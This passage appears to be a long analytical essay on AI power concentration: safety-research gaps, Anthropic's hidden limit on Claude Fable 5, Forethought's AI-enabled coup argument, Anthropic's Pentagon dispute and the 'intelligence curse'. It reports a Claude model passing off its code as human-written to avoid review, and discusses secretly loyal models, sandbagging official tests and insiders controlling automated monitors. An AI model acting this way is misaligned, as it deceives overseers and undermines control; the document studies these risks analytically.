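The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas of risk that arise when AI is in use. Papers in these areas made up 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table gives the number of papers in five of the areas, and their share of the 1,527 company papers or 3,578 university papers.

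| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic future risks first. The figures partly fit the commercial explanation. The share of papers on factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice, was twice as large at companies as at universities, while the share on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, was much smaller. But the share on persuasion was hardly larger at universities, which have no product to protect. No paper from either group dealt with users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it.

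Academics may neglect these subjects because they lack the data. Companies hold records of what users ask, how models respond and what goes wrong, and they seldom share them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers protected access to such records, with legal protection for both sides. Their count has important gaps, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and published papers show little of what companies study internally.

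An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), looked more closely at research on making AI systems safe before release. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none specifically about multi-agent safety, the study of dangers that arise when AI systems interact with one another. The companies may have published on it since.

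### Safety as error correction

Konwinski puts the case for a more open frontier in a sentence: "Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People find errors when they are free to look for them.
2. To find errors in frontier models, they need access to those models.
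3. The companies under scrutiny decide who gets that access.
4. Outsiders will therefore miss some errors, and the companies will miss many of the same ones because they use similar methods.

If each of n independent groups has a probability q of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as in the argument about misuse. With q at 10 per cent, five groups have a 41 per cent chance and fifty have a 99.5 per cent chance. Adding groups therefore makes people safer by this calculation, but it also raises the risk of misuse. The same people often count towards n in both cases, because someone who can search a model for dangerous flaws may also be able to exploit them.

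The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent. If every company used methods that missed the same fifth of all flaws, to take an invented figure, adding more companies would never raise the share found above 80 per cent. This is why Konwinski wants different kinds of people at the frontier as well as more of them.

There is good evidence that outsiders find errors when they are free to examine AI systems. Brookings cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. Konwinski's comparison with aviation gives weaker support to his case for open access. Aircraft makers don't let everyone inspect their designs, and Strauss and colleagues point out that aviation, like the car and drug industries, has independent testing and mandatory disclosure. The comparison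 supports a legal right of inspection for qualified people at least as well as it supports open access.

Whether outsiders need access to the frontier depends on the error they are looking for. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the systems' answers to a set of photographs, which an ordinary customer could get. Other work requires the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes measuring activity inside Mythos 5 to detect when it recognised a test without mentioning it in its answer. Outsiders can do similar studies on open-weight models, which have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A slightly older model is often enough to find a flaw common to all large language models, but it won't reveal a flaw in one company's training methods or one that first appears at a new level of capability.

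Companies control access to closed models but often grant it. For example, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5. Companies have reasons to invite these evaluators, who can embarrass them and whose approval they value, but they can also decline to invite them again. Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. In a newspaper column, Sharma and Monalisa warn that universities can become dependent on the owners of the infrastructure they need for research, which gives academics a reason to avoid offending those owners.

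The claim about shared blind spots is the hardest to test, because undiscovered errors can't be counted. Three rival companies all lack papers on multi-agent safety, which is some evidence for the claim. However, universities' neglect of addiction suggests that the whole field shares some blind spots. Researchers often move between universities and companies and take their habits with them. Wider access would help less if the newcomers had the same training and interests as the people already inside.

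Companies also find and publish many of their own errors. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Some safety research requires a developer's scale, and some requires secrecy. For example, Anthropic had experts use a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards to test how much it could help plan a biological attack, and few people would want the full results published. The error-correction argument is much stronger for flaws that a company has little reason to look for or disclose, such as harm to its users or bad decisions about its own power.

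### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has additional safeguards. Its 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, disclosed that Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at helping users develop frontier language models, without telling them. Konwinski later criticised this policy.

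Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original passage, which gives three examples of methods Anthropic might use. The company could alter the user's request before the model processed it, adjust the model's internal activity while it composed an answer, or add a small set of extra weights that changed its behaviour. The targets included pre-training software, systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. By contrast, when Fable 5 blocked a request about biology or cybersecurity, it openly passed the user to a weaker model.

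Anthropic said it was worried about the pace of AI development and about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

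Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science" and "anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy gave new credibility to the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. The restriction applied to kinds of request rather than named competitors, so a university team building its own training software could also have triggered it.

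Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about testing. An academic measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have unknowingly tested a deliberately weakened model and reported that the danger was low. Visible safeguards make this mistake easier to avoid. On one set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent. Anthropic could explain that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safeguard and been passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had been hidden, outside testers would have seen only the lower score.

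Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause fewer false alarms, so it could release the model sooner.

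Anthropic kept the restriction. Anyone who asked Fable 5 for help with frontier model development in one of Anthropic's apps would now get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice saying so. Software connected directly to the model would by default get a refusal and a reason. Anthropic also kept its limits on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had lifted the restriction on AI development, because the summary for Fable 5 gave the same two examples while that restriction was in force.

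The episode gives the error-correction argument some support. Outsiders spotted a bad decision almost at once, and Anthropic reversed part of it within two days. But outsiders could spot it only because the company had described the policy in its system card. Otherwise, a customer who got a disappointing answer would have found it very hard to prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

### Safety measure or commercial measure?

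Some evidence supports Anthropic's stated motive. The company's February risk report, published months before the release, described its worry about speeding up less careful developers. The restriction was narrow, and the company says it shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research.

There are also signs of a commercial motive. The restriction enforced a contract term that protects Anthropic from competition, and the system card calls the initial version "competitive use safeguards". Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. This doesn't prove that the safety argument was a pretext, since one rule can serve both purposes. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Anthropic probably had some of both motives and finds both legitimate. He condemns the secrecy but defends the restriction.

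Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. If the danger is the overall pace of development, Anthropic's own work adds to it. The company could answer that it takes better precautions than its rivals, so slowing only them still reduces the danger. That answer is coherent, but it lets Anthropic judge both its own safety record and its competitors', and act on that judgment.

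The secrecy is harder to defend as a safety measure, because Anthropic says it hid the restriction on AI development so that it could launch the model quickly with few false alarms. It had made its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity visible from the start, even though a determined attacker could probe those too.

Anthropic's later conduct could help show whether its main motive is safety or commercial advantage. If it is safety, the company should be willing to exempt developers whose precautions match its own, let someone independent decide who qualifies, and limit its own use of the model for the same kind of work when the risks are high. A commercial motive would be the better explanation if Anthropic exempted Google, its investor and rival, but refused a small laboratory with stronger safeguards. Internal records of the decision would be better evidence than later conduct. Anthropic's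 willingness to impose the restriction is weak evidence by itself, because turning away 0.03 per cent of traffic costs the company almost nothing.

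## How a few people could seize power with AI

A company that decides which research its customers get help with has considerable power, but it still has to obey the courts and the government. The most alarming argument about concentrated AI is that a few people could use it to take over the government itself. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen, even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons design, political strategy and hacking, which they say are far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Their argument has four main premises:

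1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Advanced AI could replace those people.
3. A few people will control the most capable AI.
4. Existing checks will not stop them in time.

If all four hold, a small group or even one person could take over a state with hardly any human supporters. The authors worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

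### What plotters need from other people

The best support for the first premise comes from Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In *Seizing power*, he argues that coups work like coordination games, in which each player does best by choosing whatever the others choose. Lawfare describes two other models he considers, in which coups work like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

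Suppose an army has a hundred commanders, and seventy of them prefer the existing government. A commander who backs the winning side in a coup keeps his career, and one who backs the losing side goes to prison. Each will therefore back the side he expects the others to back, almost regardless of his own preference. The coup collapses if they all expect the government to survive, but it succeeds if they all expect it to, even though most of them dislike it.

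It is hard to tell who is winning during a coup, so commanders have to guess, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. Plotters exploit this uncertainty by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses this theory to explain why plotters so often capture radio stations. He also describes a common tactic in which plotters gather the top generals, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects.

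On this account, a few battalions and a good bluff can take a country. That suggests plotters don't need much cooperation, contrary to the first premise. But they do need everyone else to stay passive, and they can't count on that in mature democracies. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so an officer who announced a coup would expect to be arrested. The new rulers also need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

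The premise is therefore sound if "cooperation" includes not resisting. That definition also makes the second premise easier to satisfy, because AI wouldn't have to replace a whole army. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if 10 per cent of a military's AI systems secretly obeyed them and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists, until nobody can stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader needs officials to carry out his orders and has to give them a justification they can accept. If AI systems could do the officials' work, he would have less need for the officials or the justification.

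### How AI could replace them

One of the three risk factors Forethought names is that AI systems could be openly loyal to an office-holder. In one scenario from its report, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. The robots then follow some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

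Writing better instructions for such robots would be hard, because in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what the law is, and a robot may not know enough to judge. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army that simply obeyed the American president would violate the evident purpose of the Constitution, but that he couldn't be confident the text forbids it. The people who wrote the Constitution had no reason to consider robot armies.

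Secret loyalty is more devious, because the institution using the AI system doesn't know whom it really serves. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies best placed to arrange this. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next, and eventually to systems used by governments and armies that don't know where that loyalty came from.

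In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. The deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Passing the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, though a determined search by people with full access to the model and its training records might still find one.

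The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A leader whose AI was far better at strategy, persuasion or hacking than anyone else's could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents, even if state institutions had hardly adopted AI. Davidson expected some of these abilities to arrive later than others. Studies of AI persuasion had already surprised him, but he thought current training did much less to develop strategic planning, because a model rarely gets to try a political plan and see how it turns out.

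The three factors can reinforce one another. A company head whose AI researchers openly obey him could order them to make the next models secretly loyal, and exclusive access to the best models would help him hide that loyalty from outside auditors. A president could use exclusive access to plan how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Slow armies and unreliable accomplices

One objection to the second premise is that armed forces automate slowly. They care a great deal about chains of command, they check what they buy, and human operators are responsible for keeping today's military AI within the law. Robots that could fully replace soldiers don't exist yet.

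Forethought replies that competition will overcome this caution. Once millions of AI researchers are improving weapons, an army that held back from automating would expect to lose to one that didn't, and the threat of war would make it easy to dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. Even partial automation could be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. An executive coup might not need military AI if AI systems loyal to the leader replaced civil servants and helped him watch his opponents.

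This reply is reasonable, but it relies on AI having already transformed weapons research. It gives little reason to expect armies to hand over control before then, and legislators would probably notice robots replacing soldiers. Davidson also concedes to AXRP that a general-purpose model wouldn't directly control every drone. An automated army would contain hundreds of specialised systems, and it might be impossible to build hidden control into all of them while military engineers were checking the designs. This difficulty mostly affects a company head, since a president could openly demand obedience as commander-in-chief.

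Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection, that plotters couldn't trust their own AI. Anyone who built a secretly loyal system would have shown that AI can conceal its aims, so they should worry that it is concealing some from them. Filan thought that even a one in twenty chance of this should deter the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced. A company could train a system to fool outside auditors and still have better tests of its own, which the system had never learned to pass. The company might also have already decided that its AI was safe enough to sell widely, and Davidson saw no reason why adding a secret loyalty would make the AI much more likely to turn on its owner. But he partly agreed with Filan, because a plotter would want to spread his AI faster and further than otherwise, and anyone worried about misalignment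 would hesitate to do that.

The risk of disloyal AI therefore deters cautious plotters more than reckless ones, and it provides no protection once somebody has decided to go ahead. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed with AI that only seemed loyal, and that the AI might later take power from whoever had used it. Standard tests have failed to detect misaligned models, which should worry plotters as well as everyone else.

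### The arithmetic of a lead

The third premise seems to conflict with the fact that only a few months separate the leading developers. If several groups have similar AI, each can use it to resist the others. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, and that the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the advantage a developer gets from a given lead. If capability doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the capability of its rival. A four-month lead gives it twice the capability if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times if it doubles every month.

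| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time at roughly four months, so the first column is closest to today's conditions. To stay within a factor of 2, a rival can be at most four months behind now, but could be at most one month behind if the doubling time fell to a month.

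The formula assumes that D stays the same throughout the lead. If D shrinks, each month contributes 1/D doublings, using that month's D. Suppose D is four months in the first month of a lead, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The leader gains 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.1 doublings, which is a factor of a little over 4. A four-month leader therefore gains much less than the factor of 16 if the acceleration begins late.

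The quantity that doubles is often the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a model that handles tasks sixteen times as long does not give its owner sixteen times as much political power. L can also change. Rivals may catch up by copying methods or hiring staff, but Forethought warns that a leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

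The third premise could also be true even if no company were ahead of the others. Executives might demand unrestricted use of a model that their own staff could use only under supervision, which would concentrate control inside each company. Forethought therefore still sees a serious risk when several developers are equally capable. This is plausible, but the executives of one company would then face rivals with equally good AI, which makes a takeover much harder.

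### Could a company overpower nations?

Cotra, writing in June 2026, starts from the claim that society will increasingly need AI to protect itself from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and armies may come to depend on it to resist other armies' AI.

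That dependence is manageable while several companies offer similar systems. Cotra worries about what happens when AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead then would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Ordinary institutions and all other AIs might be inadequate to defend against those systems. In her example, people might have to rely entirely on Anthropic's Claude to protect them from Claude.

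Such a company could gain power by selling its AI to the army and the police, which would then depend on systems that might be loyal to the company or its chief executive. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. She concludes that "private companies should not have the power of nation states."

The second route is less convincing. Weapons need factories, materials and testing as well as good designs, and a company would have to get all of these without the government intervening. Cotra calls this route only plausible and says it depends on how fast AI improves. Her first route requires less, because governments are already buying AI and would have good reasons to buy the best.

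A reader called Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, giving the executive branch a great deal of control over what the models were trained to do and when they were released. The danger would remain, because the few people in control would then be officials. Forethought also worries about this outcome, noting that a US congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI and that a government that centralised development could gain a lead of many years.

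### Is research accelerating that much?

Cotra's argument depends on automated research greatly speeding up progress, and there are signs that research is changing quickly. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, collected AI companies' own figures. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase. It also "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. That share was less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every workday of their own.

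The effect on progress is much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently been improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems probably contributed. If a doubling time of four months fell to two, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of 4 instead of 2. That is a significant change, but some researchers expect fully automated research to do more, compressing several years' progress into one.

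Amdahl's law helps explain the difference. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, and the rest continues at its old pace, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If half the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If 90 per cent of the work does, the process becomes 5.3 times as fast, and it becomes ten times as fast only when no part of it waits for people. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

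So the modest acceleration is good evidence that runaway progress hasn't started, but weaker evidence that it won't. Most of the gain would come when people handed over their last tasks, which they haven't yet done. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still choose the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The leading companies expect to hand these tasks over in 2027 or 2028, and Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. These forecasts deserve some scepticism because the companies have products to sell and investors to impress. Chips may also limit progress, because experiments need them and faster programming doesn't supply more.

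Automation could also reduce a plotter's need for cooperation from researchers inside an AI company. At present, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably have to involve engineers who might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems did the engineering, he might not need anyone's help. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside these companies and leave the rest to automated monitors. They are worried about AI systems that act against their developers, but so little human review would also help an insider who controlled the monitors.

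### Would the state see it coming?

The main objection to the fourth premise is that states have a lot of power over companies. A frontier developer depends on huge data centres at known addresses. A government can cut off the electricity, seize the buildings or arrest the executives. It would also have plenty of warning if a company started building an army.

Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He gave two reasons: fighter planes need pilots, who are trained by the armed forces and loyal to the law, and an army buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could make the pilots unnecessary, and an army could end up with one supplier if a single company's AI designed most of its weapons.

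Forethought's main reply is that a state can't stop what it doesn't know about. A company might hide how capable its internal models are, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in official tests. Governments still know little about what goes on inside these companies. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' reports on how far they have automated their research are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures.

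But secrecy is also hard for the plotter to maintain. Davidson points out that somebody might invent a better test years later and apply it to a stored copy of the model, or that employees might go through the training records. A company head who used secret loyalties would have to stay undetected from the day he introduced them until armies had adopted the systems, which could take many years. He could go to prison if he were caught before then.

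None of this protects a country from its own leader. A president can put AI loyal to him into the army and the civil service openly, claim legal authority at each step and defeat opponents one at a time. The police and soldiers who could stop a company would be under his command. Courts and legislatures could still resist, but they take months or years to act, and by then he might have replaced many of the officials who carry out their decisions. Davidson considers autocracies such as China and Russia at especially high risk because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. The case built on the four premises is therefore stronger for heads of state than for companies, at least while several developers remain close in capability.

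But a head of state would have to get the AI from somebody. A private developer could refuse to supply it for certain purposes, as one did in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had supported American forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The armed forces used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

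The two sides then spent months negotiating over what else the department might do with it. Anthropic accepted all lawful uses for national security except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "any lawful use". Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company until a Friday in late February to provide full access. TechRadar reported that he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

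On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to make the designation. President Trump said that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI.

Anthropic made an exception for fully autonomous weapons because, it said, today's models were not reliable enough and using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It made another for mass domestic surveillance, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. Better technology could remove only the first objection. As far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not affected any government mission. It called the designation unprecedented for an American company and promised to challenge it in court.

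The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law behind it was narrow and could affect only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. He said that operational decisions belonged to the military, that he wanted no part in them, and that the exceptions were limits on broad areas of use. He also apologised for the tone of an angry leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the department moved to others.

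The department presented the case as a matter of national security. After it won in court in September, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department would "NEVER compromise on national security", and Hegseth wrote that it "does what is right for the Country and our Warriors". Both posts appear in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

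Two courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because each designation used a different legal power. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised.

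The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the company's actions, not its motives, matter under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not allow the government to blacklist a company for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from work for the rest of the federal government.

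### Is a company's refusal a check?

Anthropic's refusal resembles the refusals by soldiers and officials that have limited rulers in the past. If AI replaces those people, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Forethought recommended this sort of limit a year earlier, proposing that AI companies put rules against misuse into their government contracts, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself.

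The dispute shows how weak that protection can be. The government did not need to change Anthropic's terms. It announced a deal with another supplier on the same day and punished Anthropic for refusing. A leader who wanted AI for an illegitimate purpose could do the same, as long as one capable company was willing to sell. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a leader might even be able to compel an unwilling company.

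The case against Anthropic is also serious. The company wanted exceptions to lawful use, so it was not refusing an illegal order. Nobody elected its executives, and its judgment about which weapons are reliable enough is not obviously better than the military's. If private companies could decide what a democracy's armed forces may do, they would have some of the uncontrolled power that people fear from a coup. The department could also reasonably worry about depending on a supplier whose model might refuse a task during an operation.

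It matters a great deal whether the supplier is open about its limits. Anthropic told the department what it would not allow, and the department could then go elsewhere. If the company had instead sold Claude without conditions and secretly trained it to fail at certain tasks, that would have been close to a secret loyalty. Judge Katsas feared that Anthropic might do something like this by manipulating the model. There was no evidence that it had done so to the government. Claude Fable 5, released three months after the designation, had a hidden limit. That can't justify a decision made in March, but it makes the fear harder to dismiss.

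The number of suppliers also matters. Because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Anthropic's refusal gave the company little power over the state and did little to check the state's power. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, its refusal would have been as real an obstacle to a legitimate government as to a would-be autocrat. More competition would make it harder for one company to impose its views, but easier for a ruler to find a willing supplier.

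Legislation would avoid much of this problem, because a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the government and every supplier, and voters could change it. Amodei argued in an interview published by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress should set the guardrails. A law would help less against a leader who already controlled the legislature, which is when refusals by soldiers, officials and suppliers would matter most. Neither of the two court rulings depended on whether Anthropic's limits were good. Without a law, each company sets its own limits, and the government decides how much to punish it for refusing.

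## How power could concentrate without a seizure

A few people could end up with most of the power over AI without anybody planning it or breaking a law. There would then be no coup for soldiers to refuse to join or companies to refuse to supply. As AI replaces workers, income could move to its owners. Institutions could stop responding to people they no longer need. People could come to rely on advice from AI systems built by the companies they would need to judge.

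### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people mainly because it pays. Educated workers earn more and so pay more tax, and companies offer good salaries because their rivals would otherwise hire the staff. People can also threaten those in power, by voting or by revolting. Advanced AI could remove these incentives in four steps:

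1. AI becomes able to do most work more cheaply than people.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI and of the things it needs, such as chips, energy and land.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from a few companies and little from citizens.
4. They lose their reason to invest in citizens, who can no longer bargain by withholding their work.

Drago and Laine don't think a preference for human workers would change this. Parents may want human teachers, for example, but a government with no use for educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools.

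Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. It collects 18 from workers and 8 from capital, so workers provide 69 per cent of its revenue. AI then triples the country's income to 300, but wages fall to 30. The government now collects 9 from workers and 54 from capital. Its revenue has more than doubled, and workers provide only 14 per cent of it.

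The starting figure is realistic. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that workers have received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. That record counts against the second step, since the share stayed about the same through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into harder ones, whereas AI might do the harder ones too. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as the Industrial Revolution did, while many AI researchers think it could cause mass unemployment.

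Forecasts don't settle when AI could do all human work. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could do all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the researchers had no settled view.

80,000 Hours also describes a more extreme possibility, in which one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. As a hypothetical example, if a company with 1 per cent of the world economy grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have half the total after about 12 years and 99 per cent after about 24. A real company would have to keep its lead in AI all that time, while buying land, minerals and electricity from governments that could tax it or seize its property.

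### What oil wealth does to governments

Drago and Laine take their analogy from the resource curse, the idea that natural wealth harms the countries that have it. In what political scientists call a rentier state, the government gets its income largely from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government doesn't need productive citizens and may feel less pressure to listen to them.

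Good evidence supports part of this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully moved from autocracy to democracy since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy, though the link varied notably between regions and institutions.

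Some researchers doubt that oil is the cause, because oil states may differ from other countries in many ways. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008) therefore looked at changes within each country over time, and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* re-examined the same data. It accepted that oil might not have harmed democracy before the 1970s, but found a pronounced harmful effect from about 1980, after governments in developing countries had captured oil income that foreign companies used to take. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

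If Andersen and Ross are right that the resource curse depends on who collects the money, governments that collected little tax from AI companies would not become rentier states. The companies would keep the income and the power that comes with it.

Oil seems to do much less damage to countries that are already democratic. Ross concludes that oil's most robust effect is to help autocracies survive. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries were on average 8 per cent less democratic after their peak of oil discoveries than they would otherwise have been, but finds no significant change in India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic. These results fit a view that Brooks and Kurtz describe in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, that resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries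 in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their peers, though one of its examples, Venezuela, has since lost its democracy.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil wealth. It may have survived because it was already stable and had a capable civil service when Norway found oil. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Norway may never have depended on oil enough to suffer. Oil provides around 30 per cent of its government revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Hadshar expects nearly all government revenue to come from AI eventually.

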